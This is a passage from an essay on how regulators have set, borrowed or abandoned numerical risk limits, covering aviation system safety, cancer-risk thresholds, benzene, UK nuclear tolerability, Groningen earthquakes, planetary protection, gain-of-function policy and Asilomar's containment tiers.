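Tait (1994), in *Reliability, safety and civil aviation*, says civil aviation played a particularly important part in developing modern reliability engineering. The British documents he cites include requirements for automatic landing, published in November 1961. An aircraft that lands itself in fog may leave the pilot no time to take over, so the equipment has to be reliable enough without help. A proposed method for assessing aircraft systems followed in January 1969, and the Concorde standard in July. Tait cites the November 1971 edition of the general British requirements, which came ten years after the work on automatic landing. By December 1976 the British authority was also publishing joint European requirements.

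In April 1970 the FAA required that a failure which would prevent an aircraft from flying on and landing safely be "extremely improbable", without giving a number. It attached numbers to its probability terms twelve years later, in an advisory circular called *System Design Analysis* (1982). Advisory circulars describe an acceptable way to comply with a rule, but nobody is required to follow them. Its replacement, *System Design and Analysis* (1988), described its methods as "not mandatory" and stayed in force for 36 years.

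American and European regulators then tried to bring their requirements together. In May 1996 the FAA published a notice giving the job to a working group of its Aviation Rulemaking Advisory Committee (ARAC). The group's "Arsenal" draft circular is dated 10 June 2002, and ARAC (2002) submitted its recommendations on 13 August. The new European Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) adopted them on 17 October 2003, in the first edition of its standards for large aircraft. The FAA did not publish its own final rule, *System Safety Assessments* (2024), until 27 August 2024.

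Splitting the work caused part of the delay. Other groups were revising the rules for engines, flight controls and structures, and their recommendations disagreed about failures that nobody notices when they happen. In 2006 the FAA asked another group to reconcile them, which took until May 2010. EASA proposed rules on the subject in January 2014 and adopted them in January 2020. EASA's *Specific risk and standardised criteria for conducting aeroplane-level safety assessments*, its reply to comments, ran to 226 pages including the draft text. The FAA published its proposal in December 2022.

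Manufacturers did not need to wait for the FAA's new rule. The 1970 rule already required them to show that catastrophes were extremely improbable, and the circulars described a method that the FAA would accept. In 2003 the FAA also set out a streamlined way to use the draft harmonised rules, by finding that a design which followed them was as safe as one that met the existing American rule. Manufacturers who wanted to sell aircraft in Europe had to satisfy EASA anyway. By 2024 the FAA could conclude that its new rule would cost manufacturers almost nothing, because they were already doing most of what it required.

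The British nuclear figures were officially adopted before they were routinely used, but American aviation used its figures routinely before they were officially adopted. The delay still mattered, because until 2024 American regulations did not prevent the FAA from certifying an aircraft in which an unnoticed failure followed by one more could cause a crash.

### The 2024 rule

An average risk of one in a billion per hour can hide much higher risks on particular flights. Suppose a backup device has failed without anyone noticing on 1 flight in 1,000, and the device it backs up fails once in a million hours. The average chance of losing both is 1 in a billion per hour, which meets the limit. But on flights with the broken backup, the chance is 1 in a million per hour, the same as the severe-accident rate from all causes that the British regulators started with.

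Lauda Air Flight 004 crashed because a hidden failure combined with a second one in a thrust reverser, which redirects an engine's thrust to slow the aircraft after landing. The FAA afterwards ordered a third lock for the system, so that the same accident would require three failures.

The 2024 rule requires manufacturers to eliminate such two-failure catastrophes where practical. If they cannot, the hidden failures must have a combined probability of no more than 1 in 1,000, and the chance that a further failure then causes a catastrophe must be no more than about 1 in 100,000 per hour. The original limit still applies. A design at both new maximums would have an average risk of 1 in 100 million per hour, ten times that limit, so at least one of the two probabilities has to be lower.

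The 1-in-1,000 limit is the only numerical one in section 25.1309, the main American rule on aircraft systems. The FAA had proposed applying it more widely, but moved the wider version into guidance after the avionics maker Garmin and others objected. The one-in-a-billion figure is also still in guidance. The rule itself uses the term "extremely improbable", which the FAA now defines as not expected to happen during the total operating life of all aircraft of a type.

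The rule also made the hazardous category official and extended common criteria to engine installations. It restored the ban on catastrophic single failures, which the FAA had accidentally dropped from the general rule in 1970 but industry had kept following. It made certain maintenance checks mandatory, partly because of the crash of Alaska Airlines Flight 261 in 2000, which killed all 88 people on board after a poorly lubricated part in the tail controls wore out.

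### Rates that engineers can measure

Nobody has to observe a part for a billion hours to use the number. Engineers multiply failure rates that they can measure. If a system has three independent channels and each fails once in 1,000 hours, the chance that all three fail in the same hour is

1 in 1,000 × 1 in 1,000 × 1 in 1,000 = 1 in 1 billion

Lloyd and Tye's fleet of a hundred aircraft would have about 25 failures a month in each channel, which is plenty to check the failure rate. When an aircraft crashes, investigators can look for mistakes in the analysis and regulators can change the rules, as they did after the Lauda and Alaska crashes. Ladkin says the number came from about three decades of post-war experience. The regulators who derived it had many flights, a record of accidents and parts whose reliability they could measure.

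As with the reactor's diesel generators, the multiplication is valid only if no single leak, fire or maintenance mistake can disable all the channels together. The FAA therefore treats multiple failures as a single failure unless the manufacturer can show they are independent. Engineers also inspect the aircraft zone by zone for equipment that the same event could damage.

The calculation works even less well for software. A programming error is present in every copy from the start, so three computers running the same program can all make the same mistake at once. Testing every state of a complex system may be impossible, and the FAA does not ask manufacturers to estimate the probability of programming errors. Manufacturers instead follow a controlled development process, which is stricter when a fault would be more dangerous. The one-in-a-billion estimate therefore leaves out failures caused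 by programming errors.

It also largely leaves out pilots. The FAA does not think anyone can yet calculate the probability of crew errors. The manufacturer may assume that the crew will respond correctly to a warning if it is easy to recognise and the response does not overload them. By contrast, HSE's engineers allowed a factor of ten for what their reactor calculation had missed, including human error. In 2020, after two crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX, Congress told the FAA to put more emphasis on how manufacturers document pilots' response times, and the 2024 circular carries out that instruction.

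The FAA dropped probability limits in some cases. Manufacturers had generally been unable to show that jammed flight controls were extremely improbable, so they must now assume that a jam will happen and show that the aircraft can still land safely, unless the jam occurs just before touchdown. The FAA also exempts some evacuation equipment from the probability limits, because emergencies vary too much for anyone to calculate how often it will be needed. Like the NRC, it also leaves out sabotage.

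### A limit that nobody can observe

A billion hours is about 114,000 years of continuous flight. The whole 787 fleet, at 3,000 hours per aircraft a year, would need about 300 years to fly that many hours. An engineer can calculate that a failure condition meets the limit, but nobody will ever have enough flights to confirm it. The calculation also depends on assumptions about independence, software and pilots that may be wrong. On this view, the number makes an unknown risk look precisely known.

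The FAA replies that the values "do not represent FAA accident-rate goals or expectations". Designers use them to find weak points. With two of the channels above, for example, the chance of total failure would be 1 in a million, so the designer would need to add a third or find a more reliable part. A calculated probability of 1 in a billion is also not enough for the FAA to approve a design if service records suggest that a catastrophic failure can happen.

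This is a good defence of the number as a design tool, but it means that meeting the number does not prove an aircraft is safe. The better evidence is that aircraft designed this way have had an acceptable safety record, which is also the FAA's reason for leaving the values unchanged since Concorde. But that record reflects backup systems, engineering judgement and the numerical limits together, so it does not show that a limit of one in 100 million would have worked any worse.

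## Numbers carried over from one hazard to another

Aviation regulators based their limit on aviation's own crash record. A regulator without such a record can start from a risk that people already live with, convert it to the units of the new hazard, and adjust it for the differences between the two. The arithmetic takes an afternoon, but it is harder to show that the two risks are alike in ways that matter to the people who bear them. Regulators have sometimes skipped that step and reused a figure from an older rule.

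### Half a billion mice

The most widely copied figure in American chemical regulation, a 1 in a million lifetime chance of cancer, goes back to a scare about cranberries. Shortly before Thanksgiving in 1959, the US health secretary advised people not to buy them because some contained traces of a cancer-causing weedkiller. His department then asked the National Cancer Institute what levels of such chemicals were safe, and the institute's director gave part of the problem to the statistician Nathan Mantel. This account comes from *The Myth of 10-6 as a Definition of Acceptable Risk* (Kelly, 1991), in which a toxicology consultant attacks the way agencies later used the number.

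In *"Safety" Testing of Carcinogenic Agents* (1961), Mantel and Bryan argued that nobody could determine whether a carcinogen was safe without first deciding how much risk to permit. If 100 mice receive a chemical and none develops a tumour, the true risk could still be 4.5 percent, because a risk that high would produce no tumours in 1 experiment out of 100. They assumed that a risk of 1 in 100 million counted as "virtual safety". To demonstrate a risk that low directly, with 99 percent confidence, a laboratory would have to test about 460 million mice and find no tumours.

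Mantel and Bryan therefore worked downwards from a feasible experiment. They converted each risk to a position on a bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle. For the 100 healthy mice, the calculation is

highest plausible risk at the tested dose: 4.5 percent, or −1.695

target risk: 1 in 100 million, or −5.612

difference: 3.917

They then assumed that cutting the dose to a tenth moves the risk down this scale by one unit. The dose therefore has to fall by a factor of 10^3.917, which makes the "safe" dose about 1/8,300 of the one tested. For most poisons they knew of, risk fell much faster than this as the dose fell, which would make the true risk at the "safe" dose even lower. But nobody could check the assumption at such low doses, because the test would need too many mice, as the one requiring 460 million did.

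The method allows a higher dose when the evidence of safety is better. A company that tested 1,000 mice without finding a tumour could use 1/1,000 of the tested dose, while one that tested ten would be limited to 1/190,000. The method needs a target risk as an input. When Kelly asked Mantel how he had chosen 1 in 100 million, he replied, "We just pulled it out of a hat." The method works equally well with any target, and Mantel and Bryan said that other arbitrary definitions of virtual safety might suit other circumstances.

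### From 100 million to a million

Under the Delaney clause of 1958, farmers could give animals a cancer-causing drug only if approved tests found no residue in the food. Whether a test finds a residue depends on how sensitive it is, so the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) needed a number for the smallest amount the test must be able to detect. The drug at issue was diethylstilbestrol (DES), a hormone that made cattle grow faster.

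*The DES "Sensitivity of the Method" rulemakings, 1973 → 1977 → 1979*, a set of research notes with extracts from the FDA's notices, reports that in July 1973 the FDA proposed using Mantel and Bryan's method with their risk level of 1 in 100 million, which it called "arbitrary but conservative". In its final rule of February 1977, the FDA changed the level to 1 in a million. It compared this with the average American's risk of dying in a motor accident, about 1 in 4,000, but that was a yearly risk and the cancer figure covered a lifetime. Over 70 years the motor risk adds up to roughly 1 in 60, so the gap was far wider than the FDA's comparison suggested.

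The FDA explained the change in 1979, when it proposed the rule again. Many commenters had called 1 in 100 million unnecessarily strict, and the FDA agreed that it restricted useful drugs without much benefit to health. It reasoned that the acceptable risk should be as high as possible without significantly increasing human cancer, so that farmers and food companies could use the products Congress had allowed. Outsiders had suggested figures from 1 in 20,000 to 1 in 100 million. The FDA found it difficult to choose between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in a million and chose the stricter one to be careful.

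This is a reason to prefer the lower of two round numbers, but it does not explain why those two were considered. The FDA's own principle does not explain the choice either. If a risk of 1 in 10,000 was also insignificant, the principle favoured it, and if it was significant, the choice should not have been difficult.

The change also raised the "safe" dose by much less than a factor of 100. On Mantel and Bryan's scale, 1 in a million is −4.753, so the "safe" dose after a clean test on 100 mice rises from 1/8,300 of the tested dose to about 1/1,140, roughly a sevenfold increase. If the FDA had assumed that risk falls in proportion to dose, the permitted dose would have risen a hundredfold. The permitted dose therefore depended as much on the assumed slope, which few people outside toxicology discussed, as on the risk limit that was later widely quoted.

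The version of the rule now in force, FDA's *Regulation of Carcinogenic Compounds Used in Food-Producing Animals*, dates from 31 December 1987, more than 14 years after the first proposal and 26 after Mantel and Bryan's paper. By then diethylstilbestrol, the drug that started the work, was off the market. The FDA had withdrawn its approval with effect from June 1979 (FDA decision on diethylstilbestrol, 1979).

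Kelly objects less to the number itself than to how other agencies used it. She argues that the FDA meant 1 in a million as "essentially zero", a level below which a risk was not worth a regulator's time. Other agencies then treated it as the maximum acceptable risk, particularly at hazardous waste sites, where she thought it had cost billions of dollars. None of the officials she contacted at agencies that used the figure knew where it came from. She also writes that the FDA's proposal drew only two comments, which seems to conflict with the "many" reported in the FDA's 1979 notice, unless she was counting a different round of comments.

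A number that began as a guess about mice can still be sensible for waste sites, but someone would have to justify it for those sites, taking account of who lives nearby and what a cleanup costs. In 1990 the federal rules for waste sites loosened the figure by treating 1 in a million as a starting point and anything up to 1 in 10,000 as generally acceptable.

### Benzene

In 1987 a federal appeals court ruled that the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) must set limits for hazardous air pollutants in two steps. The agency first had to decide what risk was acceptable by looking only at health. It then had to set a standard that added an "ample margin of safety", and at this step it could consider cost. The court told the agency to judge which risks are "acceptable in the world in which we live", which came close to telling it to borrow a number from other hazards.

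EPA (1988) proposed four ways to take the first step for factories and tanks that emitted benzene, a cause of leukaemia. Under Approach A, EPA would weigh all the evidence case by case, with no fixed number. Approach B allowed one case of cancer a year among everyone exposed. Approach C limited the lifetime risk of the most exposed person to 1 in 10,000, and Approach D to 1 in a million.

Whether benzene storage tanks passed depended on the choice. Before the new controls, the tanks caused an estimated one case of cancer every 10 to 20 years, and the most exposed neighbour had a lifetime cancer risk of between 4 in 100,000 and 4 in 10,000. The tanks would easily have passed under B. Under C, the result would have depended on which end of the risk estimate was right, and under D they would have exceeded the limit by a factor of at least 40.

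Most commenters supported A or D. In *National Emission Standards for Hazardous Air Pollutants* (1989), the EPA combined A with C, taking its main number from C, which hardly anyone had backed. It would normally presume that a lifetime risk of up to about 1 in 10,000 was acceptable for the most exposed person. In the second step, it would try to bring as many people as possible below 1 in a million. The final rule came out on 14 September 1989, about two years after the court's decision.

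The EPA had compiled a survey of risks to find out which ones people accept. The lifetime chances of early death in it ranged from 1 in 10 to 1 in 10 million. All the individual limits under discussion fell within that range, so the survey gave no basis for choosing among them, and the EPA concluded that no single factor defined acceptability. The agency's earlier decisions gave better support for 1 in 10,000, since many of them matched it. Kelly cites a study by Travis and colleagues of 132 federal decisions, which also found that regulators in practice accepted risks of about 1 in 10,000.

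The second step had a large effect on what the EPA required. For example, the agency required no further controls at plants that made ethylbenzene and styrene, two ingredients of plastics, although their most exposed neighbour faced a lifetime cancer risk of 2 in 100,000, twenty times the goal. Together the plants caused about one case of cancer every 300 years. Further controls would have cost around $200,000 a year and cut emissions by less than 1 percent, or more than $6 billion for each case avoided.

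The oil industry made a similar argument about companion proposals for petrol stations. According to the Los Angeles Times (1989), the American Petroleum Institute said the equipment would cost about $1 billion and have virtually no public health benefit, while the EPA estimated the harm at about four extra cases of leukaemia a year.

Congress then considered writing numerical limits of this kind into the Clean Air Act. Rosenthal, Gray and Graham (1992), in *Legislating Acceptable Cancer Risk from Exposure to Toxic Chemicals*, report that the main House and Senate proposals of 1989 would have used them to set emission standards, but that the law passed in 1990 kept a number only to pick out pollution sources that needed a closer look. They found no level of cancer risk that American regulators treated as acceptable everywhere.

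### Roofworkers, road deaths and the Thames Barrier

Britain's nuclear figures came from a more careful comparison. The Sizewell B inquiry sat from January 1983 to March 1985, according to Statewatch's *Sizewell B Public Inquiry*. Layfield's report on the inquiry asked HSE for a consultation document as a high priority. Hansard shows that an MP was pressing ministers about the document by January 1987. HSE published it a year later.

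HSE found that the highest risk of death that any large group of workers in Britain ordinarily accepted was about 1 in 1,000 a year, among people such as roofworkers and miners at the coal face. Only fishermen and some small groups, including divers and helicopter pilots, faced more. HSE made 1 in 1,000 its limit for workers. It then reasoned that members of the public should face no more than a tenth of that risk from any one plant, which gave 1 in 10,000. Afterwards, it checked this figure against the average risk of dying on the roads, and the two matched.

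The factor of ten was a judgement, but HSE had reasons for a large reduction, because workers are paid for the risks they take and people demand much lower levels for risks that others impose on them. HSE also warned that a person may not view the same yearly chance of death from two different hazards in the same way.

For accidents that could kill many people at once, HSE looked at two other British precautions. The designers of the Thames Barrier had to keep the chance of a freak tide overtopping it below 1 in 1,000 a year. At Canvey Island, a cluster of oil and chemical plants on the Thames, safety improvements had cut the calculated chance of an accident with more than 1,500 casualties to about 1 in 5,000 a year. HSE concluded that 1 in 1,000 was roughly the most that society would tolerate where it had little choice. It thought people might reasonably ask for a lower figure for reactors,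 because Britain could decide not to build them, whereas London cannot move away from the sea. HSE's 1988 figure for a whole programme of reactors was 1 in 10,000 a year.

HSE treated a nuclear accident that killed between 100 and 1,000 people as equivalent to a disaster at Canvey, although most of the nuclear deaths would come from cancer years later rather than from fire that day. It estimated that a death caused by radiation shortens the victim's life by about 15 years, and an accidental death by about 35. Weighted by years of life lost, one radiation death counts as 15/35, or 0.43, of an accidental death. HSE mostly counted them as equal, which makes nuclear power look worse in the comparison. But it also noted a view that people dread radiation more than other causes of death, though it had no figure for this dread.

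Layfield had wanted the figures to be based on public opinion. By July 1988, 24 organisations and individuals had commented on the document, according to Hansard (1988), so HSE had learned rather little about what the public thought.

Barnes's inquiry into Hinkley Point raised the most specific objections. He wanted the average risk to workers at a plant kept below 1 in 5,000 a year. HSE rejected this as a regulatory standard because the average depended entirely on who was counted, and including contractors or office staff would change it without making anyone safer. HSE did accept his stricter figure for people living near new nuclear stations, partly because a new station could broadly achieve it.

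By 1992 the approach was already spreading to other industries, and HSE pointed out that each industry could put its own numbers into the three bands.

### Gas fields and driverless cars

The Netherlands arrived at a numerical risk limit for earthquakes in about three years. Gas extraction in the province of Groningen had caused small tremors for decades, but a stronger one near the village of Huizinge in August 2012 led the mining regulator to warn that worse could follow. In 2015 the Meijdam committee, which advised the government, recommended that nobody's yearly chance of being killed by an earthquake, mostly through the collapse of a building, should exceed 1 in 100,000. The committee would allow a chance of up to 1 in 10,000 for a limited time while builders strengthened people's homes.

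The Dutch government was planning to use 1 in 100,000 as the minimum level of protection against floods, but its limit for homes near chemical plants was ten times stricter, at 1 in a million. Which number suits earthquakes caused by gas extraction depends on whether they are more like floods or industrial accidents. The ground shakes as it would in a natural disaster, but a company causes the shaking and can stop it. The chemical plant looks like the better comparison in terms of consent.

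The dispute continued despite the number. Residents and local authorities challenged the government's decision on how much gas to extract, and in November 2017 the country's highest administrative court annulled the decision because the minister had not justified it well enough. Extraction ended in 2023.

The European Union's technical rules on automated vehicles include a risk figure based on road accident data. A 2019 law called for the rules, and the European Commission adopted them in August 2022 as Implementing Regulation 2022/1426. Manufacturers must define their own acceptance criteria for the risk that remains after testing. A note to this requirement gives an indicative figure of 1 death in 10 million hours of operation, derived from data for cars, buses, coaches and lorries. Manufacturers may use another measure if they can show that it leads to comparable safety.

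If 1,000 driverless taxis each ran for ten hours a day, they would complete 3.65 million hours a year. At exactly the indicative rate, one person would die about every 33 months. This rate matches the Concorde total for all system failures, but it counts deaths, while the Concorde total counted accidents, each of which could kill everyone on board.

The European figure comes from a close comparison, because an automated taxi does the same job as an ordinary one on the same roads. But an average from accident data includes drunk and exhausted drivers, so a vehicle that only matched it would be less safe than a good driver. Britain's Automated Vehicles Act of 2024 instead calls for principles that aim for vehicles to be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers, without specifying how many deaths that means.

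### When a number can be borrowed

Borrowing a number assumes that people who accept one risk ought to accept another of the same size. This is most plausible when they get similar benefits from both. The American advisers who compared reactors with coal plants in 1980 had a good case here, because both produced electricity and they compared the risks per kilowatt-hour. HSE's table of everyday risks includes five hours of solo rock climbing every weekend, which carries a yearly chance of death of about 1 in 100. That figure doesn't show how much risk a chemical works may impose on its neighbours, because climbers take their risk for their own enjoyment.

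Consent is harder to match, so regulators usually make the borrowed number stricter, as HSE did with its factor of ten. Such a factor is reasonable if the people exposed have some say in the decision. It does less for people who bear the risk while others get most of the benefit, which was the complaint in Groningen. It is also doubtful that road deaths show consent, since people drive because they need to get to work, and most would prefer safer roads.

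The two risks must also be in the same units. The cancer figures cover a lifetime and most of the others cover a year, so comparing them requires dividing the cancer figures by about 70.

| Figure | As stated | As a yearly risk | What it counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mantel and Bryan | 1 in 100 million per lifetime | 1 in 7 billion | Cancer |
| FDA | 1 in a million per lifetime | 1 in 70 million | Cancer |
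| EPA, most exposed person | 1 in 10,000 per lifetime | 1 in 700,000 | Cancer |
| HSE, broadly acceptable | 1 in a million per year | 1 in a million | Death |
| Groningen | 1 in 100,000 per year | 1 in 100,000 | Death |
| HSE, upper figure for the public | 1 in 10,000 per year | 1 in 10,000 | Death |

The American and British versions of "one in a million" therefore differ by a factor of 70. The EPA's upper figure is close to the level at which HSE stops pressing for improvements, although it looks as lax as HSE's own upper figure.

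Even after this conversion, the estimates differ in how regulators obtain them. Statisticians count road deaths, but nobody can count the cancers caused by a trace of benzene, so the EPA calculates them from pessimistic assumptions, such as that a person breathes the most polluted air near the plant all day for 70 years. The result is an upper bound, and the true risk is probably lower. HSE's early reactor estimates did not fully account for human error, so they were too low. A benzene plant and a reactor with the same calculated risk could therefore pose very different actual risks. The EPA acknowledged in 1989 that it could set its goals as fixed numbers but could not estimate risks with comparable confidence.

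A usable estimate is the only one of the three conditions that public agreement cannot supply. Regulators could borrow 1 in 100,000 for earthquakes because seismologists and engineers could model how the ground would shake and which houses would fall. Without an equivalent model for AI, regulators cannot use a borrowed number to make decisions.

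## Numbers that were withdrawn or never set

Long work on a risk limit does not always produce a number. The industries covered so far all ended up with one that regulators or engineers use, but other fields dropped theirs or never set one. COSPAR, the international Committee on Space Research, set a numerical limit on contaminating other planets in the 1960s and dropped it in 1984. The United States government paid for a quantitative assessment of research on dangerous pathogens and then wrote rules without a number. The biologists who met at Asilomar in 1975 to discuss recombinant DNA never proposed a number, and official guidelines followed within sixteen months.

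### Microbes on Mars

A spacecraft that carries living microbes to Mars could spoil the search for life there, because a later mission might mistake their descendants for Martian organisms. The National Research Council's *Preventing the Forward Contamination of Mars* (2006) traces the attempts to limit this risk. In 1964 COSPAR accepted two limits. The chance that a lander carried any living organism had to be below 1 in 10,000, and the chance that an unsterilised orbiter or passing craft accidentally hit the planet could be no more than 3 in 100,000.

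COSPAR soon replaced these interim figures with a broader limit of 1 in 1,000 on the chance of contaminating a planet during the "period of biological exploration", the years scientists would need to look for life. Each spacefaring nation received a share of the allowed risk. The National Research Council dates the new limit to 1969, while the National Academies' *The Goals, Rationales, and Definition of Planetary Protection* (2017) dates it to 1967. To set a limit for a single mission, planners had to guess how many missions there would be. One early calculation assumed 60 landers and 30 other craft.

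Engineers then estimated the risk from each mission with a chain of factors:

chance of contamination = N × R × P(survival) × P(impact) × P(release) × P(growth)

N is the number of organisms on the spacecraft before sterilisation, and R is the fraction left afterwards. The other factors are the chances that an organism survives the flight, that the craft reaches the surface, that the organism gets out, and that it then reproduces on Mars. The formula works only when the result is much smaller than 1.

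A hypothetical lander carries 300,000 bacterial spores, the number allowed on the Viking landers of the 1970s before sterilisation. If 1 in 10 spores survives the flight, 1 in 10 of those gets out, and the lander is certain to reach the surface, the chance of contamination is 3,000 times the chance of growth. Sterilising the lander as NASA sterilised Viking leaves 30 spores and makes the chance of contamination 10,000 times smaller. The table shows the results for three growth figures that a National Research Council committee recommended in 1978 for different parts of Mars.

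| Landing site | Chance of growth | Contamination, unsterilised | Contamination, sterilised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surface, away from the polar caps | 1 in 10 billion | 1 in 3.3 million | 1 in 33 billion |
| Below the surface, away from the caps | 1 in 100 million | 1 in 33,000 | 1 in 330 million |
| Polar caps | 1 in 10 million | 1 in 3,300 | 1 in 33 million |

If this mission's share of the limit were 1 in 100,000, the unsterilised lander could go to the first site but would exceed its share by a factor of 3 at the second and 30 at the third. Whether the spacecraft has to be sterilised therefore depends on the growth figure. Crash records could help estimate the chance of impact, and engineering models the chance of release, but there was little scientific basis for estimating the chance of growth. Between 1964 and 1978, estimates of it varied by a factor of up to ten billion.

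Even the count of organisms was less reliable than it looked. Technicians heated samples from the spacecraft to 80°C, spent three days trying to grow what was left, and counted the colonies. Methods that rely on growing microbes can miss as many as 99 percent of them.

After the Viking landers sent back the first substantial measurements from the Martian surface, NASA asked the National Research Council to evaluate the growth figure. The 1978 committee thought the chance of growth was extremely low but not zero. It wrote that it recommended a value "reluctantly", because COSPAR's policy could not work without one, and that nobody should use the value for anything else. The members had reached their figures subjectively, and scientists went on arguing about them despite the new data.

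Some people who accepted this kind of calculation also criticized the limit. In *Biological Losses and the Quarantine Policy for Mars*, Steg and Cornell counted the scientific loss from missions that failed to collect data as well as the loss from contamination, and suggested that the requirements might be too strict.

In 1982 NASA proposed replacing the approach, and COSPAR agreed in 1984. COSPAR now sorts missions by destination and by what they will do there. A mission to Venus has almost no requirements, and a Mars lander that looks for life needs much more thorough cleaning than one that doesn't. No Mars mission flew under rules based on the 1978 growth figures. In 1992 another National Research Council committee called it "difficult, if not impossible" to estimate the potential for contaminating Mars.

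COSPAR kept some numerical limits. According to the National Academies, the rules for some Mars landers still allow no more than 30 spores on the surfaces of the craft. They also require further sterilisation if the chance of accidentally landing in a region where microbes might grow is above 1 in 100. These limits depend on inputs that people can work out, unlike the number COSPAR dropped, which depended on a guess. Technicians can count spores, at least by their standard test, and engineers can calculate the chance of missing a landing site.

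### Research on dangerous pathogens

Gain-of-function research gives a microbe new or stronger abilities, such as spreading more easily between mammals. It can help scientists prepare for a pandemic, but an altered virus that escaped could start one. In October 2014 the American government paused funding for such work on influenza and on the coronaviruses that cause SARS and MERS. According to its minutes, the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB) had to advise first on the design of an independent risk-benefit assessment, and then on how officials should judge proposed studies (NSABB (2016)).

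The board issued its advice on the design in May 2015. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main funder of American biomedical research, hired the consultancy Gryphon Scientific to carry out the assessment and commissioned a separate ethical analysis. Casagrande (2016), Gryphon's lead investigator, described the eight-month study in *Risk and Benefit Analysis (RBA) of Gain of Function Research*. It assessed accidents quantitatively but deliberate misuse only "semi-quantitatively". In both cases, the aim was to find how much riskier the altered pathogens were than the natural ones.

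A relative increase in risk cannot be compared with an absolute limit. Suppose that altering a virus makes a laboratory ten times as likely to start a pandemic. The yearly chance might rise from 1 in a billion to 1 in 100 million at one laboratory, and from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 at another. A limit of 1 in a million a year would allow the first laboratory to operate but not the second, yet the assessment would give the same factor of ten for both. Gryphon could not give absolute figures because too much information about laboratory safety was missing, including some that researchers could in principle have collected.

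Outside experts had little time to check Gryphon's assessment. Klotz (2015), in *A Commentary and Analysis of Chapter 6 in Gryphon Scientific's Report*, had less than a month to comment on about a thousand pages, so he examined only the chapter on accidents. His own analysis largely used Gryphon's numbers. In January 2016 the board was asking whether the assessment had overstated or understated particular risks, according to NSABB's *All Session I Presentations* (2016).

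More accident reports also would not improve the estimates of misuse. They would help an analyst estimate how often a worker pricks a finger or a filter fails, but not how often someone will steal a virus to release it. The NRC left sabotage out of its safety goals because of the same problem.

The federal guidance that followed in 2017 set no numerical limit and left reviewers to judge whether a project's benefits justified its risks. A broader policy replaced it in 2024. In May 2025, an executive order called for new rules and suspended federally funded work that might count as dangerous gain-of-function research. The White House missed its deadline, and a former NIH contractor who had reviewed drafts told Reason (2025) that there was no practical reason for the delay.

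The new policy (United States Government, 2026) is dated 20 July 2026. It bans federal funding for research that seeks, achieves or has "a substantial risk" of achieving any of seven outcomes, such as making a pathogen more transmissible, if the research could seriously harm society. Research that only has the potential to produce such an outcome can go ahead if an independent body decides it falls outside the ban. "Potential" means that experts would expect the outcome with "a non-trivial likelihood". The government calls this a shift from a list-based to a risk-based approach, but the policy gives no figure for "a substantial risk" or "a non-trivial likelihood".

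Two careful reviewers could agree that an experiment has a 1 in 50 chance of making a virus more transmissible and still disagree about whether that is a substantial risk. Baer (2026) expects that deciding what counts as substantial will often depend on scientific judgement, and lists this first among the open questions in *New Federal Policy Prohibits Certain Gain-of-Function Research and Restricts Certain International Projects*, a lawyer's guide for research institutions. SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (2026) reports that even some scientists who want tighter regulation fear the vague wording will make the rules less clear.

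NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) kept the suspension in place until agencies issued guidance, due within 120 days, and set up the review body, due within 90 days. On 17 November, the day the guidance was due, Jones Day (2026) reported that a government working group would still explore further rules, including for privately funded research. Twelve years after the first pause, the government had a ban and a review process but had not stated what level of risk was acceptable.

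### Asilomar

Recombinant DNA combines genetic material from different organisms. In July 1974, soon after the technique became practical, a committee of the US National Academy of Sciences called for a pause in certain experiments. About 150 scientists met at Asilomar in California the following February to decide whether the pause should end. In *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules*, Berg, Baltimore and colleagues (1975) admitted that nobody knew how likely the feared dangers were and that the first estimates would be "intuitive". The participants still agreed that most of the work should go ahead, with precautions matched to a ranking of the hazards.

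| Level | Example of an experiment | Some of the precautions |
|---|---|---|
| Minimal | Moving genes between bacteria that already exchange them in nature | Lab coats, no eating or smoking |
| Low | Putting DNA from cold-blooded animals into bacteria | Restricted access, no sucking liquids into pipettes by mouth |
| Moderate | Putting DNA from mammals into bacteria | Gloves, air pressure that keeps microbes in, bacteria that grow poorly outside the laboratory |
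| High | Making a virulent human pathogen resistant to a useful antibiotic | Airlocks, showers, treated exhaust air, rigorously tested host organisms |

The scientists thought some experiments too dangerous for any existing laboratory. These included copying DNA from highly pathogenic organisms and growing more than ten litres of bacteria that could make a harmful product.

To use this scheme, biologists only had to agree on which experiments were riskier than others. They thought monkey DNA was riskier than frog DNA because it was more likely to contain hidden viruses that could infect people, and they did not need to know how likely that was. They could also reduce the risk without measuring it. Berg and colleagues expected specially weakened bacteria to make experiments safer "by many orders of magnitude". If such a strain is 100,000 times less likely to survive outside the laboratory,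 its chance of spreading there falls by about the same factor, whatever the original chance was.

An NIH committee turned the recommendations into detailed guidelines. Maxine Singer, an Asilomar organiser, wrote that this took a year and a half of intensive work. NIH's director announced the guidelines on 23 June 1976, less than two years after the call for a pause. They assigned containment according to "perceived hypothetical risk", a phrase from the Congressional Research Service's (1982) summary of the Asilomar report.

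The ranking saved time, but other factors probably helped too. The researchers had asked for the pause themselves and wanted to get back to work, and NIH could attach conditions to its grants. The scheme also dealt with a narrower problem than the pathogen policy does. The Asilomar statement was about accidents and did not discuss deliberate harm. Airlocks and weakened bacteria do little to stop a trained scientist who intends to make a weapon.

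### The judgement inside a tier

The main objection to tiers is that they hide a decision about acceptable risk. A laboratory that follows every rule for moderate containment still poses some risk to its neighbours, and whoever wrote the rules decided that this risk was low enough. In the *Summary of the Proposed Guidelines for Research on Recombinant DNA Molecules*, Daniel Callahan, commenting on the draft, asked whether scientists should have to show that there was no harm or the public should have to show harm. Assigning an experiment to a tier settles that question without anyone having to state the answer.

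The Mars rules show that a hidden judgement can sometimes be worked out afterwards. The National Research Council pointed out that a fixed standard of cleanliness and a limit on contamination together still imply a value for the chance of growth. For the sterilised lander above, with 30 spores and a share of 1 in 100,000, that value is about 1 in 30,000. If the true chance is higher, the lander exceeds its share. An engineer who certifies that there are only 30 spores never has to defend the implied chance of growth.

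The objection is right that numbers have an advantage here. The formula required scientists to write down a value for growth on Mars, and that is how they discovered that they disagreed by a factor of up to ten billion. But writing it down did not settle the disagreement, because no evidence could show who was right. The calculation made an arbitrary choice look like a measurement, which a tier at least avoids.

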